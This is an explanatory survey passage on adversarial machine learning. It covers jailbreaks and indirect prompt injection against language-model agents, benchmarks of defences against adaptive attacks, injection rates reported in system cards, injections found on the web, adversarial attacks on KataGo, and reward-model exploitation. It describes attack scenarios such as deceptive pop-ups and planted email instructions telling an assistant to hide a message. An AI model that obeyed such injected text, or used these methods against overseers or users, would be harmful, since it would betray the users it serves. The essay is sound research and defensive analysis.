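Every method described here reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether this is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis in which Tsipras and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, meaning that better training would not remove it.

A simple example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. Suppose one strong feature of an image indicates the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it. Another 1,000 faint features each point towards the right class by 0.1 on average, with random variation of standard deviation 1. Their sum indicates the right class 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each of them by 0.2 reverses their average direction and reduces that to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. To reach 99.9%, a classifier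 has to let the faint features override the strong one, which gives the attacker control of the result. This trade-off comes from the data, so no training method can avoid it.

The argument proves that some tasks have an unavoidable trade-off. Recognising photographs is one of them only if the fragile features contain information that robust features lack. People's ability to resist small adversarial changes suggests that it isn't, at least for everyday objects. The trade-off in the example would disappear if the strong feature were always right, because a classifier that used only that feature would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a different definition of robustness could reconcile accuracy and robustness.

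Bunzel's figures can't settle the dispute, since they cover only the methods people have tried, but they do show that the loss of accuracy has shrunk. The robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% ordinary accuracy, 25 points below the best undefended model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4%, and the gap was 14 points. One robust ImageNet model was 0.39 points more accurate than the undefended version of the same design. However, Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, so a better-trained undefended version might have been more accurate.

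The loss matters to anyone choosing a model now, even if it is avoidable in principle. Bunzel suggests that a business might accept a 2-point loss in return for protection against attack, but that a 10-point loss could make the model unusable.

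## Attacks on deployed language models and agents

Most defences for image classifiers assume that the attacker can change a picture only slightly, but someone attacking a language model can usually write anything. The two main attacks on language models are jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer by finding a prompt that gets the model to break the developer's rules. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party works against the user by placing instructions in something the model will read while serving that user.

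| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Anyone who can put text where the model will read it |
| Victim | The developer, and anyone the forbidden output later harms | The user |
| Way in | The prompt | Web pages, emails, documents, results from tools |
| Usual aim | Content the model should refuse to write | An action the user didn't ask for, or a leak of the user's data |

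If a company screens job applications with a language model, an applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the model to recommend them. This is an attempted injection, and the company is the victim. An employee who coaxes the same model into writing something its developer forbids is jailbreaking it. The terms vary a little, and Google describes jailbreaking a chatbot as "direct injection".

The damage an injection can do depends on what the model can do. It can make a chatbot that only summarises pages give a false summary, but it can make an agent use its tools to forward a file or send a payment from the user's account.

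### Why injection is possible

When a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, the software around the model joins three pieces of text: the developer's instructions *s*, the user's request *u* and the page *d*. The model then calculates

*P*(next token | *s* ⊕ *u* ⊕ *d*),

where ⊕ means joining end to end. The same parameters process every token, whoever wrote it. A jailbreaker chooses *u*, and an injector chooses some or all of *d*.

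Chat software puts special markers between the parts of a language model's input, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, so it can fail on text unlike those examples. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) slightly overstates the problem by saying that nothing in the sequence marks one part as the developer's standing instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) more carefully describes it as the lack of a *reliable* way to preserve the boundary between instructions and data.

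Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and some programs pasted them into database queries. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data.

A strict rule against following instructions in *d* would also make agents much less useful. A user may want an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page, or to handle the requests in a colleague's email. Whether an instruction in the data is legitimate depends on what the user wants, which the model must infer from the same sequence of tokens that contains the instruction.

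### Where the definition of an adversarial example strains

The attacks described earlier change an image with a known label, within a budget ε, and succeed if the model then mislabels it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that attacks on language models mostly lack a natural budget and a clear test of success, and that good attacks are harder to find.

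Researchers who study image classifiers need a budget, a limit on how much the attacker can change the picture, because the right answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct, so the altered picture has to stay close to the original. For a language model, a rule against giving out instructions for explosives applies to every prompt, so there is no original to stay close to. The model fails if it gives the instructions, whether the attacker changed two words or wrote a ten-page story. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything.

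Some threat models for jailbreaking let the attacker fine-tune the model or prune parts of it. A jailbreaker doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities as long as it still outputs the forbidden information. Allowing the same access to an image classifier would be pointless, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can easily make it inaccurate. Prompt injection also has no natural limit on what the attacker can change, because attackers can write whatever they like on their own web pages and can spread an attack over several steps of an agent's work.

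Success is also harder to define. It is easy to check whether a classifier's label has changed, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early jailbreak studies searched the answers for set phrases. Most now use another language model as the judge, which Rando and colleagues criticise. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless. The attack may also fool the judge. A defence that blocks whatever a similar judge would call harmful gets a nearly perfect score, but it may not stop the attacks that the judge misses. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, because people without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

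A dispute in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a model has been jailbroken. Shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. The two sides disagreed partly about whether the model had written the text, which someone could in principle check, and partly about how much a forbidden answer must help a criminal before it counts as a jailbreak.

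Injections are easier to score, and Rando and colleagues accept that an injection's goal is often clear. For example, an evaluator can check whether the agent sent an email. Building a realistic test is harder because it needs a working mailbox, websites and tools, and adding new tasks to it takes a lot of work.

Finding the worst attack is harder with text than with images because tokens can't be changed by small amounts. PGD improves an adversarial image by changing every pixel slightly and recomputing the slopes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens, and about 2 million ways to change just one token in a given string. An attacker who knows the parameters can still compute slopes, because the network represents each token as a list of numbers. But a slope describes the effect of a tiny change to those numbers, and even the nearest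 real token may be too far away for the slope to predict the effect of switching to it.

An automated attack also needs a quantity to maximise. Harmfulness has no formula, so programs have used substitutes such as the probability that the model's answer begins by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting searches as close to random, and report that human experts found stronger attacks than programs did. The gap between experts and programs has probably narrowed since, given the attack algorithms that AI agents invented in *Claudini*.

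These difficulties also affect defence. Randomized smoothing guarantees that a prediction stays the same within a certain radius of the input, which offers little protection if the attacker can replace the whole input. Adversarial training needs near-worst-case attacks, which PGD provides for small changes to images. For text, developers mainly train on attacks they already know. Because a model could resist every jailbreak by refusing every request, they also have to show that the defended model is still useful, and no single accuracy figure covers everything people do with a language model.

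### Is the field making progress?

Rando and colleagues conclude that another decade of this work may fail to produce meaningful progress. The version of their paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They expected disagreement and discussed several opposing views in the 2025 version.

One response to the complaint about lack of progress is that the field has finally taken on the right problem. Real attackers were never limited to changing each pixel by 8 levels. Researchers could have set equally artificial limits for text, such as allowing only a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to. This is a good defence of the choice of problem, but it doesn't contradict the complaint, since a realistic problem can also be hard to make progress on.

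Rando and colleagues dispute the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images. The argument for that view is that a language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while a classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give cats that label. Rando and colleagues reply that a user can split a forbidden request into questions that each look harmless, which makes it unclear which output the model should have withheld.

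Some people think layers of filters around a model can make failures rare enough in practice. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers have protected users, but they worry that outsiders can't test a system properly when its parts are secret and its owner updates it without notice. A researcher who finds that an attack has stopped working may not know whether the model became more robust or the company blocked that one attack.

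The most direct challenge is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues allow that this may be true of average attacks but say worst-case security has barely improved. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in early 2025. Some results since then support it and others contradict it, depending a good deal on the model and the attacker.

### Defences against attackers who adapt

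Adaptive attacks got past all 12 of the language-model defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, and a November 2026 benchmark found much the same for agents that use websites. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built local imitations of ten real sites. They gave the agent an ordinary task on each site, such as finding the cheapest television, and added an attacker-controlled pop-up. The pop-ups looked like normal notices about security checks, sign-ins or permissions. Their buttons led to a file download, a fake sign-in form or a page requesting permission, and the screen did not show the address behind each button.

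Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of agent, both running on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. A browser-use agent receives a picture of the page and a list of its buttons and fields, while a computer-use agent receives only the picture. The researchers counted an attack as a compromise if the agent requested the file, typed something into the sign-in form or granted the permission before any defence intervened. They determined this from the agents' actions and the sites' logs, so they didn't need a language model as judge.

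In the adaptive version, the attacker knew how the defence worked but not its parameters. A language model rewrote the pop-up after each failure, for at most ten rounds, using the defence's feedback. The table gives the compromise rates for four of the defences.

| Defence | Browser-use agent: fixed → adaptive attack | Computer-use agent: fixed → adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% (fixed only) | 92.0% (fixed only) |
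| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which analyses the picture of the page | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| Examples of cautious behaviour in the prompt | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, roughly as often as the fixed attack did with no defence.

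SnapGuard's good result against the fixed pages was largely accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and the plain borders in the browser agent's screenshots pushed most pages below the threshold. This resembles the image defences that disabled an attack without removing the weakness. DeAction's alarms are better justified, since enabling notifications has nothing to do with finding a television. But it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages with the browser agent, and users are unlikely to leave a tool on if it interrupts them that often.

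Several of these defences had cut the success rate to nearly 0% on an older set of pages, where the pop-ups stated the malicious request openly. The defences seem to have been detecting the look of an injection, and the newer pop-ups look like many ordinary web notices. A person might well click on some of them. One could object that this is ordinary phishing aimed at a machine, and that no defence that reads only the screen could do much better, because the screen doesn't show whether a pop-up is malicious.

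Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The compromise rate on the fixed pages fell to 0%, but the detector flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups with the computer-use agent and 76.7% with the browser-use agent, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general.

Retraining the agent itself raises a different problem, which is whether the attacks used are varied enough. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH, who ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies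 against three attacks that neither had seen.

The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. At its worst, attackers hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The difference of eight tasks is small, and the 40 tasks were deliberately hard ones on which simple attacks had already broken the unprotected model. Both copies were trained on attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that such training is worse than none.

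The researchers' explanation is that a tool tends to repeat a trick once it works. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, so changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text can count as variety. Thousands of working attacks may therefore use only a few techniques. If so, the number of attacks a vendor has collected is a poor guide to how well its agent will resist a new one.

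The team's own method, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacking program for finding new ones. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a public set of everyday tasks for agents, standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The hardened model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so its safety did not come from giving up whenever a page looked suspicious.

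### Injection rates in recent system cards

The web-agent benchmark and the retraining study both used small open models. Anthropic publishes injection rates for its much larger models in system cards, the reports that accompany each release. The rates depend heavily on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in force, as the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the following figures from that card.

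| Where Opus 4.6 was working | Safeguards | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained coding environment | None | 200 | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended thinking | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, with extended thinking | None | 200 | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with extended thinking | On | 200 | 57.1% |

Anyone quoting a single figure for this model could honestly choose 0% or 78.6%.

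But repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% within ten and over 99% within 100. The gap suggests that some scenarios are much harder to break than others, and that repeating an attack on the hard ones achieves little.

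Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports much lower attack success rates. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

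These figures are the best available evidence against the claim that nothing is improving, and they are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the 2026 title. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% comes from the same test applied to two successive models, and 15 attempts is more than many attackers will get.

The argument about worst cases still holds. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a true success rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in about one test in twenty. They also aren't a random sample of what a determined attacker would try, because such an attacker keeps looking until something works. Attackers benefit from scale too, since an injection that works 0.1% of the time will hijack about ten agents if 10,000 read the page containing it.

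Anthropic's 0% and the 92% that Zhang and colleagues measured can both be right, because they come from different models and different attacks. Anthropic's result is limited evidence about the security of the cheap agents that many companies will run. Zhang and colleagues did not attack Opus 5, so their result is limited evidence about that model.

Other developers have been more cautious in public. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), from Google, says it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Both companies therefore have reason to limit what a hijacked agent can do, as well as to try to make hijacking rarer.

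### Injection outside the laboratory

Researchers keep demonstrating that agents in real products are vulnerable. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. These demonstrations don't show how often criminals attempt such attacks or how often they succeed, and most of the first-hand evidence about criminals concerns attempts rather than successes.

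Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts of prompt injections online. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. Fewer than half of the matches from that archive were real injections, because tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Two further sources, which list devices and servers connected to the internet, brought the total to about 15,400.

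Many of these injections aren't criminal. In the web archive, the site's own operator had written 81% of them, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect the site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation, for example by getting a model to recommend a product. Text that a site owner adds to stop a model from summarising a page counts as an injection because it works against the user who asked for the summary, but many people would sympathise with the owner.

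Khodayari and colleagues tested such text in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page arrived as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which shows, for instance, whether a sentence is in a comment or the article. Models can evidently make some use of cues about where text came from, even though those cues arrive in the same sequence as everything else.

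Google ran a similar search in 2026, using pattern matching, then its Gemini model, then human reviewers. It found pranks, advice to AI readers, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make an agent delete its user's files. Google judged the deletion attempts unlikely to succeed, and most of the authors seemed to be experimenting or joking. It did not find significant numbers of the advanced attacks that researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though a relative increase doesn't show how common such pages are.

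Both searches probably miss the best attacks. They look for known phrases, and the pop-ups that Zhang and colleagues designed contain none. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, and neither search covers private email, where an attacker can target a particular person's agent.

Later reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing injection tools.

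Pages like the ones Zscaler found show that someone attempted an attack, but not that any agent made a payment. The web searches also don't show that injection has been harmless so far, because evidence of a successful attack would be in a user's payment history or an agent's logs, which outsiders can't search. A user whose agent has quietly forwarded a file may never find out.

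## Did deep learning make manipulation a pressing problem?

The 2013 discovery that tiny changes to a picture could fool a deep network drew a great many researchers to a field that had been small. Vassilev and colleagues, in their taxonomy for NIST (2025), count more than 11,000 papers on attacks against machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. Much of this work relies on an argument that goes roughly like this:

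1. Deep models that are accurate on ordinary inputs fail on inputs that an attacker can find.
2. Making the models more capable does not remove the weakness.
3. Real attackers will exploit it.
4. Being fooled costs more as models gain authority.
5. Security therefore has to cover a model's whole life cycle, from its training data to its daily use.

The evidence for these claims is very uneven.

### The spam filters of 2004

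The attacks on image classifiers are ample evidence for premise 1, but much simpler models fail in the same way. Many papers date the field to 2014, which Biggio and Roli call a misconception. Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters in 2004, and Lowd and Meek did so again in 2005.

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights add up to more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 4 and a message contains "prize" (2.5), "free" (1.5) and "click" (1.0), for a total of 5. If the spammer writes "pr1ze", which the filter has never seen, the total drops to 2.5. Or the spammer can keep the wording and add "meeting" (−0.8) and "agenda" (−0.7), which brings the total to 3.5. Both messages get through, and people can still read them.

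Real spammers used both tricks. In 2005 they began putting their messages inside attached pictures, where text filters couldn't read them. Filter makers responded with fingerprints of known spam pictures and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, which made them look like the distorted letters that websites use to keep bots out, so filter makers trained classifiers on the visual features of spam images. Image spam has since declined, but Biggio and Roli note that spammers kept inventing new tricks.

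Gilmer and colleagues extend the objection beyond machine learning. An attacker may also be able to fool a hand-written program, and camouflage fools people. They see adversarial examples as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once someone optimises against it.

Deep learning did change several things. The spam filter used a list of words, but a deep network often takes raw pixels or sound, which an attacker can adjust in steps too fine for a person to notice. Deep networks also took over perceptual tasks such as recognising faces. People are good at these tasks, so they have little reason to expect mistakes that no person would make. Attackers can also get the slopes they need from standard training software.

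Many developers now start from the same pretrained model, and NIST warns that relying on such models makes organisations more vulnerable. Researchers have also found single perturbations that each fool several networks of different designs on most images.

Anyone with access to a linear filter can read its weights and see why it passed a message. A deep network may have billions of weights, few of which mean anything on their own, so a developer who sees a failure may not know which other inputs would cause it. Gilmer and colleagues consider this a good reason to study learned models in particular, because the models' failures need not resemble human errors or ordinary software bugs.

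Premise 1 is therefore true of deep models, but it was also true of earlier ones. Deep learning made the failures easier to find and harder to explain. It also made models good enough for people to use them in tasks that attackers have reason to target, which probably matters more than any of the technical differences.

### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Models may make these mistakes only because they aren't very good yet. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, says that people working on AI safety have often assumed that models would become robust as they became more capable.

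Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran the clearest test of this idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, where they attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than any person, it learned by playing against an opponent that was trying to win, and an attacker can only place stones or pass.

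Researchers trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to its parameters. The first adversary needed only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

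So they trained another adversary against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training took. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and that estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 steps of search per move, which is more than enough to beat the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

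The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs can beat it, but people can learn its strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. Eventually, the old adversary won none of 50 games against one repaired version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same version at a higher search setting.

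Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of repair. The first was the KataGo developers' own, which had by then continued for much longer. A new adversary, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at a superhuman search setting. It used a different trick, getting KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then forbid the recapture it needs. For the second repair, the researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The resulting program could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds, but a new one, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games against it. The third repair replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks also beat that version.

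The repairs usually worked against the attacks used in training but not against variants that a person would counter in the same way. They also made attacks require more computing power, especially when KataGo searched for longer. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more adversarial training could make the computing power needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

Go programs may also be unusually fragile. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, where a program practises only against an opponent that plays exactly as it does. So although the Go results show that superhuman skill doesn't guarantee robustness, they don't show how robust other capable systems are.

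### Whether larger and newer models are harder to fool

Language models allow a more direct test of the effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on the same tasks and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens, chosen by an algorithm, to each input. On film reviews, the attack almost always succeeded against a model with 7.6 million parameters, but less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

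They also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the old success rate with less than twice the computation. This favours the attacker, but the advantage shrank as models grew. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it.

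In public competitions, people have tried to manipulate commercial models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules while acting as agents. More than 60,000 attempts worked, and a model's robustness had little to do with its size or capability. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a later contest with 13 models, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the more capable models.

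Who made a model seems to matter more than how capable it is. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that more capable models in OpenAI's GPT family generally resist injection better than smaller ones. Across developers, though, *AutoPI* (2026) reports that model family matters more than capability, probably because models from the same developer share safety training, which differs between companies. Howe and colleagues also found that larger models were consistently more robust on the one task where they tested models with safety training. They suggest that larger models learn more from each training example.

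Training models against attacks helps. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI used an automated attacker to generate prompt injections while training GPT-5.6, which became more robust during training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that experts and attack programs can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading models, but that doing so now takes significantly more effort.

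Progress in robustness can also reverse. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that robustness to the same automated attacks improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but most of that gain was lost in Fable 5.1. This suggests that robustness does not come automatically with capability, since a minor update would then be unlikely to undo it.

Longer reasoning has a similar limitation. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI reported robustness gains from longer reasoning. Wu and Xiang (2025) point out in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that this result assumes the attacker can't see the reasoning. When they exposed the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made models less robust.

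Premise 2 is therefore correct if it means that capability alone doesn't remove the weakness, but not if it means that nothing helps.

### What real attackers do

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defending image classifiers did not describe a plausible attacker. They grouped attackers by the inputs they could submit and looked for a realistic example of each group.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
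|---|---|
| An image that nobody can tell from a given original | None found |
| Any version of a given original that keeps its content | An intimate photograph of a victim, altered to get past a social network's filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to people nearby | A disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
| Anything that carries the attacker's payload | Spam or malware |
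| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

The first row most closely matches the standard research problem, which allows only small perturbations. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to detect, but Gilmer and colleagues found no case where subtlety was essential.

They also asked whether an attacker would choose this method over a simpler one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow down in storms, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so the cars need to cope with missing and misread signs anyway. An intruder facing both a camera and a guard would do better with a good mask than with patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

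In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved computed adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. When the detector is uncertain about a page, it passes the page to human analysts.

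According to NIST, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain pages. (Slides by Apruzzese and colleagues give about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022.) The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images. Most of the other uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The analysts received only the pages that made the detector uncertain. A well-computed adversarial page would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would never reach them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

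A better reason to expect simple attacks is that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least money and time. Research papers rarely measure both. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any figure for money, and none counted people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

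Attackers also have to get past defenses other than the model. Facebook's spam detection, another of the paper's cases, has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks such as repeated querying, and few events reach the last layer, which uses deep learning. Spammers don't see the result immediately, so they may never learn which layer blocked a message.

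Many supposedly real attacks were demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. NIST likewise notes that researchers carried out the best-known evasions of commercial filters for malware and email. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) still reported no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cited Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than making a new search.

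Identity checks provide clearer evidence of malicious attempts. ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, reported more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face-matching step in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim pandemic unemployment benefits fraudulently. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

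The figure of 80,000 counts attempts rather than successes and comes from a company that sells fraud protection. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* reported that estimates of national unemployment fraud attributed to ID.me's chief had risen from $100 billion to $400 billion within months. He replied that the first figure wasn't a direct quotation and that the later ones reflected more data. These estimates don't discredit the count of attempts, which measures something else, but they are a reason not to rely on its exact value.

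Industry surveys suggest that many practitioners weren't worried. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues that takes its title from a practitioner's response to the idea of securing machine learning, "Why do so?" This lack of worry may mean that attacks were rare, or that companies weren't detecting them. The survey also predates the widespread use of agents, which attackers now target with instructions hidden in web pages.

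Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "it" refers to. If "it" means any input designed to make a model err, spammers, phishers and benefit fraudsters have exploited the weakness for years. If "it" means only tiny computed changes, there is hardly any public evidence that criminals use them. That gives defenders little reassurance, because it suggests that attackers can often succeed without such changes.

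### When the fooled model has authority

A spam filter's mistake may only put an unwanted message in someone's inbox, but an agent that manages the inbox can do much more harm. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks normal and the user misses the deadline. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant's final answer concealed what had happened.

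The expected damage from each attempt is the success rate multiplied by the average harm from a success. If better training cuts the success rate from 5% to 0.5%, but the average harm rises from $10 to $1,000 because the model can now make payments, the expected damage rises from $0.50 to $5. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if models don't become easier to fool. In a survey that Dziemian and colleagues cite, 62% of organisations were experimenting with AI agents, though this figure doesn't measure how much authority the agents had.

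The contestants' success rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user, because contestants could read the conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. A criminal emailing a stranger's assistant would usually have neither advantage.

Developers also give models authority over other models. They often train a reward model to score answers roughly as people would, then train the main model to produce answers that score highly. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that this makes the reward model a target even without an attacker, because training searches for answers that score highly, whether or not they deserve to.

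If a reward model greatly overrates one answer in a million, ordinary testing will probably miss the error. But if training generates ten million answers, about ten will be overrated, and each high score makes similar answers more likely. The model being trained can end up giving bad answers routinely, even though the reward model scored almost all the early answers accurately.

A model trained against a faulty reward model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, but it need not be fooled by the inputs that fool the reward model. This isn't quite the same as inheriting a weakness from a pretrained model, where inputs that fool the pretrained model may also fool a model fine-tuned from it.

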